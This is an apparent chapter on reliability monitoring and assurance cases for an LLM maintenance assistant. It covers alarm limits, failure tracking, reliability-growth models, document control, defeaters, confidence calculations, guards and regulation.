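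| Alarm limit | Time between false alarms at 0.1% | Delay if the rate rises to 0.5% | Delay if it rises to 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 points | 7 months | 8 days | 40 days |
| 12 points | 3 years | 12 days | 91 days |

Pan and colleagues recommend choosing a test according to the consequences of false alarms and late detection. At a failure rate of 0.5%, the assistant makes four more serious failures a day than its target allows. The lower limit prevents about 15 serious failures each time the rate jumps to 0.5%, but adds one or two investigations a year. This seems worthwhile, provided engineers keep taking the alarms seriously. Neither limit detects a doubling of the failure rate quickly, because 100 answers a day contain too few failures. The calculation also assumes that failures are independent. If one scrambled manual causes several at once, there will be more false alarms than the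 table shows.

### From a reported failure to a confirmed repair

An alarm does not identify the fault. To find and remove it, engineers use a *failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system* (FRACAS), which follows each failure from the first report to a confirmed repair. Suppose a technician reports that the assistant gave 54 newton metres for the P-40 pump. The engineers take these steps:

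1. Record the question, the answer, the retrieved passages and their revisions, and the versions of the model, prompt and index. Vinay warns that without such records, nobody can reliably work out weeks later why the system gave an answer.
2. Classify the failure by severity (class 4) and by where it began (the corpus).
3. Find the cause, which here is the upload procedure that left revision C in the index.
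4. Repair the index and the procedure, then search the log for other technicians who received the old torque, since their pumps may need attention.
5. Confirm the repair by asking about the P-40 and about other manuals with recent revisions.

Repeating the original question is not enough for the last step, because a narrow repair might correct only that answer. If superseded procedures had been causing eight serious failures a day, the daily sample would contain 0.8 of them on average. If the repair had done nothing, there would be only a 4% chance of finding none in four daily samples, so four samples without one are good evidence that it worked. For a fault that causes one failure a month, equally strong evidence would take more than two and a half years, so the engineer has to test that repair with questions aimed at the fault.

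### Counting failures against use

To judge whether the assistant is improving, a manager needs to compare the number of incidents with how much the assistant is used, measured in questions or hours of work, for example. If incident reports rise from six to nine a month while questions rise from 20,000 to 30,000, the rate of reported failures has not changed.

Pan and colleagues show how much this matters with data on driverless cars. Companies that test the cars in California report *disengagements*, in which a car leaves autonomous mode. These are not crashes. The data cover 479 disengagements from December 2017 to November 2019. For each company, the researchers modelled the number in a month as

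N ~ Poisson(exp(α + βt) × miles)

where *t* is the month and *β* shows whether disengagements per mile are rising or falling. The intervals in the table follow from their estimates.

| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Change per month | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −2.1% | −5.1% to +1.0% |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −7.0% | −9.1% to −4.7% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −13.6% | −20% to −6% |
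| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +0.8% | −3.6% to +5.5% |

Waymo had the most disengagements but the lowest rate, because it drove by far the most miles. Its slight apparent improvement became indistinguishable from no change after Pan and colleagues corrected for *overdispersion*, which is more variation in the counts than a Poisson model assumes. The improvements of Cruise and Pony AI remained. The model assumes that the variance of the counts equals their average, but the variance of Waymo's monthly counts was about twice their average. Pan and colleagues therefore multiplied the standard error of *β* by √2.03, which raised it from 0.011 to 0.016.

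The correction widens the intervals but doesn't explain the extra variation, which could come from new routes or changes in the fleet. The assistant's failures will probably be overdispersed too, since one bad upload can cause many failures in the same week. A month with few failures after a bad one is therefore weak evidence of improvement.

### Reliability growth

When engineers repair the causes of failures, the failure rate should fall. *Reliability-growth models* fit a curve to this decline and use it to predict future rates. In the Musa–Okumoto model, one of several that researchers have fitted to the driverless-car data, each failure leads to a repair that lowers the rate by the same percentage. If λ₀ is the initial failure rate and θ the proportional reduction per repair, the rate after *n* questions is

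λ(n) = λ₀ / (1 + λ₀θn)

Suppose the assistant starts with three serious failures per 1,000 questions and each repair lowers the rate by 2%. It reaches the target of one per 1,000 after about 33,000 questions and 55 repairs, which is about a month of use. This assumes that someone notices every serious failure. If the engineers learn only of the failures in the random sample, a tenth of the total, reaching the target takes about 11 months.

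The model also assumes that technicians keep asking the same mix of questions, that repairs introduce no new faults and that nothing else changes. These are strong assumptions for a knowledge system. A prompt edit that fixes one kind of answer can damage another, as happened with Claude Code. Engineers can treat retraining as a repair if they compare failure rates before and after, but a replacement model brings its own faults, so the old curve cannot predict its failure rate. They should start a new curve or include the model version as a variable.

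Reliability can also seem to grow when technicians get tired of reporting errors, because the number of reports falls much as it would if the assistant were improving. A curve based on the random sample avoids this problem but takes longer to show a trend.

### Looking after the documents

New documents can introduce new faults even after the software is repaired. Each document therefore needs a named owner responsible for its content and a date by which the owner must review it. Reviewing all 20,000 documents every year would mean reviewing 80 each working day, or about 13 hours of work a day at ten minutes per document. It is more practical to review the most-used and most dangerous procedures every year and the rest less often.

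The organisation also has to decide what happens when a document's review is overdue. If the software removed every overdue document, the assistant would decline many questions it could have answered correctly. For a paint code, a reminder to the document's owner is probably enough. For a procedure that could injure someone, the assistant should stop answering from the document until the owner has reviewed it.

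Withdrawing a superseded revision should be part of issuing the new one. As a safeguard, software can compare the whole index with the document office's register every night and report any document that is no longer in force. Unlike a sample, this check covers every document, so it would find revision C even if nobody had asked about the P-40. The organisation must also remove copies from caches and from pages written by a model. It should keep withdrawn revisions in an archive outside the search index, because engineers need them to investigate old answers.

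Finally, the system must not use text that a model wrote as evidence. Suppose the assistant gives a technician the wrong torque, the technician pastes it into a shift report, and the software adds the report to the index. The next search finds two sources that agree, although one is a copy of the assistant's mistake. A provenance mark records who or what wrote a passage, but a mark inside the text can disappear when someone copies the passage. The index should therefore also record where each document came from and, for values and procedures, accept as evidence only documents that the document office has issued.

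Under this rule, the assistant can still use shift reports to find the right page, but it cannot cite them for a torque value. It would also be unable to cite some useful knowledge, such as a technician's note that the bolts on older pumps tend to seize. The owner of the manual can check such a note and issue it as a controlled document, which the assistant may then cite.

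## Building and judging the assurance argument

By this stage the organisation has hazard tables, test results and a daily sample of marked answers, and someone has to decide whether they justify letting technicians rely on the assistant. An *assurance case* sets out the reasoning for that decision. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is fit for a stated use in a stated setting, and it is called a safety case when it is about safety.

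Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, trace the practice to a British committee of the 1970s, which found that detailed safety rules encouraged firms to comply without thinking and were often out of date by the time they took effect. Britain therefore began to require operators to assess their own risks and show that their controls were adequate, first in a few industries and later on offshore platforms and railways. The approach also suits knowledge systems, because a rule written for one generation of models would soon be obsolete.

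### Claims, arguments and evidence

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines the three basic parts of every case. A *claim* is a true-or-false statement about a property of something. *Evidence* is an artefact, such as a test report, that establishes facts people can trust. An *argument* is the rule that links the evidence, or smaller claims, to the claim they support.

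Engineers usually draw these parts as a tree because the full text can be very long. The safety case for an air traffic control system may run to more than 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025, *LLMs as Judges*). The two common notations are Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) and Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). The table shows one small claim about the maintenance assistant in each notation.

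| Role | CAE | GSN | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement to establish | Claim | Goal (rectangle) | The index contains no withdrawn revision |
| Reason the support is enough | Argument | Strategy (parallelogram) | A document is in force only if the document office's register lists it |
| Facts | Evidence | Solution (circle) | Last night's comparison of the index with the register |
| Conditions | Sideclaim, in some versions | Context, assumption or justification | The register is complete |

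A GSN diagram can look more precise than it is. Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, point out that GSN does not define whether a goal needs all the goals below it or only one. It also leaves readers to judge the effect of an assumption. The diagram's author should state both in words.

### The maintenance assistant's case

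*Software for Dependable Systems* (National Research Council, 2007) argues that a useful claim has to be explicit, because no system is dependable in every respect and under all conditions. The assistant's top claim, set out earlier, is that fewer than 0.1% of questions get a seriously wrong answer when technicians in the organisation's own workshops use one named version. The claim holds until a set review date.

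Suppose the organisation chose the cheaper way of marking, in which an LLM judge reads all the answers and a technician checks those it flags. The case then rests on five subclaims:

| Subclaim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 1. The test questions match what technicians ask | A random sample from the log, in the technicians' own words |
| 2. The marking catches at least 80% of serious failures | Results on known errors that engineers planted among the answers |
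| 3. The marking confirmed no serious failure in 3,750 answers | The test report |
| 4. The system in use is the one in the test | Records of the model, prompt and index, and the nightly check against the register |
| 5. The organisation will notice if the failure rate rises | The daily sample of 100 answers and its alarm limit |

All five subclaims have to hold to support the top claim. The first four support it through the earlier calculation that, at this catch rate, 3,750 answers are just enough for the 0.1% target at 95% confidence. The fifth is needed because the top claim has to stay true until the review date.

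The second is the weakest. To see why, it helps to separate what a piece of evidence measures from what it means, as Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) do in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*. The test measured that the marking confirmed no serious failure. This means that the failure rate is low only if the marking would have found the failures. One way to judge how well evidence *E* separates a true claim *C* from a false one is a measure that the statistician I. J. Good proposed:

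log [ P(E | C) / P(E | not C) ]

Suppose the assistant's true rate of serious failures is either 0.01% or 0.5%, and marking finds none in 3,750 answers. If marking catches 80% of serious failures, the chance of this result is 74% at the lower rate and about one in three million at the higher, so it is very strong evidence for the lower rate. If marking catches none of them, the result is certain at both rates. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and the 3,750 answers provide no evidence about which rate is true.

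### Attacking the case with defeaters

People who write an assurance case tend to look for support and stop once they find it. *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby's method, is meant to counter this by making doubts part of the case. Its goal is *indefeasible* confidence, meaning that assessors believe the claim and also believe that no credible new information would change their minds.

*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) describes a process in which anyone can attach a doubt, even one as vague as "I think there's something missing here", to any part of the tree. An investigator then sharpens the doubt into a *defeater*, a specific reason to disbelieve that part, and builds a small argument for or against it. While a defeater is open, the part it challenges and everything above it, up to the top claim, count as unsupported.

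If the investigation sustains the defeater, the developers have to change the case and perhaps the system, unless the risk is small enough for the organisation to accept as a *residual risk*. If the investigation refutes the defeater, the case can stay as it is. The investigation stays on file either way, because the next assessor will probably have the same doubt.

**The test questions do not match use.** This is a defeater for the first subclaim. Suppose the engineer compares last month's log with the test and finds that unanswerable questions have risen from 5% to 10% of the total, while look-ups have fallen. The test had about 188 unanswerable questions, which count as about 150 because the marking misses a fifth of failures. By the rule of three, 150 clean results show only that the serious failure rate on such questions is below 2%. These questions could add at most 0.1 percentage points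 to the overall rate when they made up 5% of use, but at 10% they could add 0.2 points, which is twice the target.

The defeater is sustained, although nothing suggests that the assistant has got worse. Only another 188 unanswerable questions without a serious failure would be needed to bring the limit back to 0.1%.

**The judge shares the model's errors.** To test the second subclaim, engineers plant 50 serious errors among the test answers. Forty are invented or misread values, and ten are accurate quotations from superseded revisions. The judge has to catch at least 45 for the engineers to be 95% confident that it catches more than 80% of errors like these. It catches 39, all of them invented or misread values. It misses all ten superseded quotations because it reads the same passages as the assistant, and those passages support the answers.

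The engineers can add a step that looks up each cited revision in the register, after which the marking catches 49 of the 50. They then have to mark the 3,750 old answers again. According to the fault tree, superseded procedures cause serious failures on 0.04% of questions even under optimistic assumptions. At that rate, there is a 78% chance that the old answers include at least one such failure, and the test allowed none. The assistant therefore probably has a fault that the original marking missed, and the organisation would have to build the register check into the assistant and test the new version.

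**The corpus has changed.** Since the test, the document office has revised 600 of the 20,000 documents and added manuals for a new aircraft type, so the fourth subclaim looks false. A defeater can itself have a defeater, and there is a good one for the revisions. The office issued revisions at about the same pace during the several weeks of the test, so the engineers were already testing the system on a slowly changing corpus. If the nightly check also shows that the new revisions have replaced the old ones, the part of the doubt that concerns revisions is refuted.

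The same reply does not work for the new aircraft type, because the test contained no questions about it. The organisation can exclude the type from the claim until someone has tested the system on it, or it might accept the risk for a while. If 1% of questions concern the new aircraft and up to 1% of those get a seriously wrong answer, the overall rate rises by up to 0.01 percentage points, a tenth of the target. That risk is tolerable for questions about paint codes and sealants, but not for questions about pressure-release steps.

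### The complaint that safety cases are paperwork

Some safety cases have been done badly. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's *Nimrod Review* (2009) found that it had missed the danger that destroyed the aircraft. The review also found that the people who compiled the case had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years, and that the work had become an exercise in completing documents.

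Nancy Leveson, whose accident model underlies STPA, made a more general objection in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). She said that someone whose job is to argue that a system is safe will notice evidence that it is and discount evidence that it isn't. She thinks engineers should instead try to show that the system is unsafe, as hazard analysis does.

Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter, having people who know the equipment write them, and renaming them "risk cases" to make their purpose clear. Using defeaters addresses Leveson's criticism more directly, because looking for reasons against the claim becomes part of writing the case. I. J. Good's measure also helps, because it takes into account how likely the same evidence would be if the claim were false.

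These replies are sound, but an author who needs approval quickly can list three easy defeaters and refute them. Someone other than the person who needs the case to pass should therefore raise the doubts. For the maintenance assistant, an experienced technician and someone from the document office would be good choices, because the developers might never have thought of the ten superseded quotations.

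### Language models as critics

Models can also suggest doubts, or defeaters, about an assurance case. *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026) studied 171 defeaters written by a language model for two real cases, one for a car's adaptive cruise control and one for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider from its own beam. One of the better defeaters was that the collider's case relied entirely on a single monitoring system to detect beam loss.

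Two safety experts scored each defeater from 0 to 2 on whether it stated what was wrong, where, and why. Both gave most of the explanations of "why" the top score, but they often disagreed about which defeaters deserved it. On the cruise-control case, they gave the same score for "why" to 42 of 75 defeaters (56%), slightly less than the 57% expected by chance. Agreement on "where" was better, but only moderate.

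Rohlinger and colleagues then trained a program to predict the scores, and it reached an average F1 of 0.84. This would help to sort a long list of defeaters. However, the program learned mainly from defeaters on which the experts had agreed, and a defeater can score well for being specific even if the doubt it raises is unjustified. The study also does not measure how many important doubts the model failed to raise, which matters most to an assessor.

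Yu and colleagues tried the related task of reviewing whole cases in GSN. They turned established review criteria into formal rules, put the rules into prompts, and tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, all now old. Most of the reviews were fairly good, and DeepSeek-R1's were the best. But the models sometimes reported problems that did not exist or made comments too general to act on, so Yu and colleagues still want a person to refine the reviews. Current models would probably make both mistakes less often.

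An organisation loses little by asking for such a list, since a person can dismiss a bad suggestion in a minute. But it is risky to treat a short list as a sign that the case is strong, because a model from the same family as the assistant and the judge may miss the same problems they do.

### Why a little doubt can dominate

Suppose the case survives, and an assessor is 95% sure that the rate of serious failures is below 0.1%, or one in 1,000 questions. *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) shows that this belief is consistent with an expected failure rate much higher than 0.1%.

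Let *P* be the unknown failure rate, *y* the claimed limit and *x* the assessor's doubt, so that

Prob(P ≤ y) = 1 − x

The probability that the next randomly chosen question fails is the average of *P* over everything the assessor considers possible. The assessor has said nothing about how belief is spread on either side of *y*. To find the worst case, put all the belief below the limit exactly at *y*, and all the belief above it at 1, where every question fails. The average is then

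(1 − x)y + x = x + y − xy

With *x* = 0.05 and *y* = 0.001, this is 0.00095 + 0.05 = 0.05095, or 5.1%. At 1,000 questions a day, that is 51 serious failures instead of one. Nearly all of the 5.1% comes from the 5% doubt, so a claim ten times stricter, with the same 95% confidence, would lower the result only to 5.0%. To bring the worst case down to 0.1%, an assessor would need to be 99.91% sure that the rate is below 0.01%.

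The 5.1% is a limit, not a forecast. Nobody believes there is a 5% chance that the assistant gets every question seriously wrong, and a handful of correct answers would rule it out. Bishop and colleagues therefore repeat the calculation after some failure-free use. Applied to the assistant, their method gives these results:

| Further questions without a serious failure | Worst-case probability for the next question |
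|---|---|
| 0 | 5.1% |
| 10 | 0.28% |
| 100 | 0.12% |
| 1,000 | 0.10% |

The improvement is large, but it depends on three conditions. The questions have to be new, because an assessor whose 95% figure already rests on the 3,750 test answers cannot count them again. The questions also have to be representative, and the marking has to be perfect. If the assessor doubts that the judge can recognise a superseded procedure, another 1,000 answers passed by the same judge do not reduce that doubt. The table therefore applies only to doubts about the assistant, and in this case the doubts about the test are larger.

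The bound also never falls below the original 0.1%, however long the assistant runs without failing. Bishop and colleagues show how to avoid this limit for simple software, where an expert may believe there is some chance that it contains no faults. Long use without failure then raises that chance, but no one could seriously believe that a language model has any chance of being fault-free.

A less pessimistic calculation asks how bad things would be if the argument were wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby give the formula

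R = P_ok × R_ok + (1 − P_ok) × R_not ok

where *P_ok* is the confidence in the argument and the two *R*s are the risks if it is right and if it is wrong. If all failures together, serious or not, affect 3% of questions, serious ones cannot exceed 3%. The expected rate is then at most 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 3% = 0.245%. This is still more than twice the target, but it is a figure that an organisation can plan around. It also suggests a use for weak evidence. A rough test that only shows the rate cannot be above 1% would reduce the expected rate to 0.145%.

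### Putting a number on the whole argument

The 95% in that calculation was an assumption. Many researchers have proposed rules for calculating it from the assessor's confidence in each part of the case, but the rules give very different answers. The table applies four of these rules to the assistant's five subclaims.

| Rule | All five at 95% | Marking at 50%, the rest at 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the confidences | 77% | 41% |
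| Add up the doubts and subtract from 100% | 75% | 30% |
| Average the confidences | 95% | 86% |
| Multiply the doubts and subtract from 100% | Over 99.99% | Over 99.99% |

Multiplying doubts works when an argument gives independent reasons for the same conclusion. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a claim that software has no unreachable code, with 95% confidence from testing and 90% from static analysis. If the two methods miss different problems, the remaining doubt is 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5%. A weighted average works when subclaims divide the risk between them, such as one for each hazard.

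The assistant's subclaims are neither. If any of them is false, the top claim loses its support, so the first two rules apply. The first assumes that the subclaims are independent, and the second is safe however they are related. Bloomfield and Rushby used to recommend these two rules for every argument, but now keep them for cases like this one because the calculated confidence in a large tree shrinks towards zero at every level.

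Graydon and Holloway doubt that any such number should be trusted. They examined twelve published methods and tried to make each produce an absurd result by changing its published example. They succeeded with nine. Two of the other three had no worked example they could reproduce.

In one kind of counterexample, each of 20 hazards has a subclaim, and the evidence for one subclaim is almost worthless. Many methods still produce high overall confidence because the other 19 outweigh it. In another kind, the calculated confidence depends on how the author divides the argument. If confidence is 95% in one subclaim and 50% in another, the average is 72.5%. Splitting the stronger subclaim into ten parts, each still at 95%, raises the average to 90.9% without any new evidence. In a third example, confidence that the list of hazards was complete fell from 99.9% to 0.01%, but confidence that the system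 was safe fell only from 90.0% to 86.4%.

Graydon and Holloway also found very little testing of the methods. One team had compared its formulas with the judgements of 31 master's students. Another had asked 21 safety experts whether its approach would make assessments more accurate, and 13 agreed while eight had no view. Neither result shows that the numbers these methods produce are right.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that they calculate confidence only after people have accepted the logic and dealt with the defeaters. An assessor would already have rejected a worthless subclaim, so averaging could not conceal it. They consider the ten-way split contrived, because confidence in each small piece of a test campaign should be lower than in the whole. In the third example, their method multiplies by the confidence in the hazard list, so the result would fall to about 0.009%.

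This resolves the extreme cases. It works less well for a subclaim at 80%, which an assessor might well accept and an average would then hide. A better formula also does not provide the controlled experiments or studies of past systems that Graydon and Holloway asked for.

Part of the trouble is that one number cannot distinguish bad evidence from scarce evidence. Herd and colleagues use *subjective logic*, which keeps belief, disbelief and uncertainty apart. With *r* favourable observations and *s* unfavourable ones, the three are

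belief = r / (r + s + 2), disbelief = s / (r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

If a reviewer catches 40 of 50 planted errors, uncertainty is 4%. If the reviewer catches four of five, the success rate is the same but uncertainty is 29%. The scheme also requires a stated justification for every step from one claim to the next. Bloomfield and Rushby think that methods like this try to judge logic, doubts and strength at once. For the planted errors, though, it is useful to separate uncertainty from the success rate, because more tests reduce uncertainty.

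Numbers are more reliable for comparing ways to spend effort. With confidence at 50% for the marking and 95% for each of the other four subclaims, multiplication gives 41% for the whole case. Raising the other four to 99% would bring that to 48%, while raising the marking alone to 90% would bring it to 73%. This comparison supports spending the next month on the marking, even if neither figure is accurate. A list of the remaining doubts is a much better basis for approval than a statement that the case is 73% certain.

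### Whether an LLM component can be assured at all

Nothing in the assistant's case explains why the model gives right answers, and engineers from the older tradition see this as a fundamental gap. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby divide the engineering of critical systems into eight steps. The first five describe the system's surroundings, state what it must do, find the hazards, set safety requirements and check that these requirements deal with the hazards. The sixth specifies how the system works, the seventh verifies that it works that way, and the eighth is the assurance case.

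Steps six and seven are the problem for a trained network, because nobody understands how it works in enough detail. Bloomfield and Rushby require "near-complete understanding" of a critical system, since no feasible amount of testing can show that failures are rare enough. In *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (2024), they argue that an LLM has no explicit model of the world, only statistical associations, and conclude that LLMs are "completely unpredictable".

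In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) propose placing trust in *guards* rather than in the AI component. Guards are simpler programs that surround the AI component and block unsafe results, and engineers can understand them fully. The system can then have strong assurance even with weak assumptions about the AI. Engineers have long treated bought-in software of unknown quality in the same way.

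For example, in the early 1990s the designers of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in England wanted to claim that its protection software would fail on no more than one demand in 10,000. Bishop and colleagues recount that experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant found that one in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a second, simpler protection system built from hardware could support a stronger claim than before. The regulators accepted the one-in-1,000 figure for the software, and later tests supported it.

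Others accept evidence about behaviour in place of understanding. Zhao's acceptance claim for a chatbot requires only representative tests, a stated population and a fixed version. Pan and colleagues propose a *reliability case*, a written argument that includes the conditions of use and the events that make its evidence expire. Lee and colleagues argue that cases for AI have to rely more on statistics and comparison, such as showing that a system does no worse than the process it replaces. For the assistant, this would mean comparing it with technicians who search the manual themselves or don't consult it.

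No one can predict which question the assistant will get wrong, but engineers can estimate how often it fails on each kind of question and use the result, so "completely unpredictable" is too strong. Software engineers had the same argument decades ago. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues recall experts insisting that a probability of failure was meaningless for a program. They answer, as Zhao does, that the probability is meaningful because nobody knows in advance which inputs will arrive. The same reasoning applies to a language model.

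Bloomfield and Rushby are right that whether testing is enough depends on the failure rate being claimed. They focus on systems that may fail no more than once in a million demands, or far less often, and they accept that testing can suffice for everyday risks. Tests can support a failure limit of 0.1%, but not a limit of one in a million for answers that could injure someone. Those answers need to rely on a component the organisation understands completely, such as the program that opens the approved page.

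Understanding how a system works also lets an engineer predict what it will do in untested conditions, which test results don't allow. Test results no longer apply when technicians start asking harder questions, but the register check needs no retest because it compares two revision letters regardless of the question. A sensible assurance case therefore relies as much as possible on checks like this one and uses statistics for the rest.

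Guards have limits too. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that a self-driving car's guard may itself need machine learning to perceive the road. Guarding the assistant is similarly difficult where meaning is involved, because a simple program can confirm that 45 newton metres is the approved torque for the P-40, but not that the technician was asking about the P-40.

The disagreement matters less to a maintenance organisation than it may seem. Bloomfield and Rushby report that no modern aircraft accident has resulted from a failure to verify that software met its specification. They attribute the accidents to earlier steps, as with the Boeing 737 MAX, whose designers had not dealt properly with the failure of a single sensor. An organisation can carry out those earlier steps for its own assistant without knowing what happens inside the model.

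### What standards and law require

No general standard or law sets a maximum failure rate for a knowledge system, and few require an assurance case for one. Yu and colleagues list several standards that promote assurance cases for particular products: ISO 26262 for cars, UL 4600 for autonomous products and ISO/PAS 8800 for AI in road vehicles. These standards don't cover question-answering assistants, but an organisation could borrow their structure.

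The next edition of IEC 61508 will probably leave LLMs outside its bands. The standard also has an older gap. Bishop and colleagues noted that the 2000 edition gave no guidance on how confident anyone had to be that a system was in its band. ISO and IEC have published a technical report on functional safety and AI, ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), which describes methods but imposes no requirements. They have been developing it into a specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440.

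In the European Union, Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but gives no figure for that level. The instructions for use must declare the system's accuracy and how the provider measured it. If a system keeps learning in use, its developers must limit the risk that biased outputs feed back into later inputs. A knowledge store that a model writes for itself carries a similar risk. Most of these duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed moving the date to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

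An assistant that only answers technicians' questions may not count as high-risk, but one that serves as a safety component of critical infrastructure could. Either way, the top claim in the assistant's assurance case would be a good draft of the declaration that Article 15 requires, because it includes the measure, the users, the version and the level of confidence, which a bare accuracy percentage would omit.

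The United States has taken a voluntary approach. In 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued a draft evaluation method called TEVV-Athlon. As Pan and colleagues summarise it, evaluators state their objectives, build tests for the particular context, apply the measurements, and then question the resulting evidence. An organisation with an assurance case like the assistant's would already have done most of this, including questioning the evidence, which is the purpose of defeaters.
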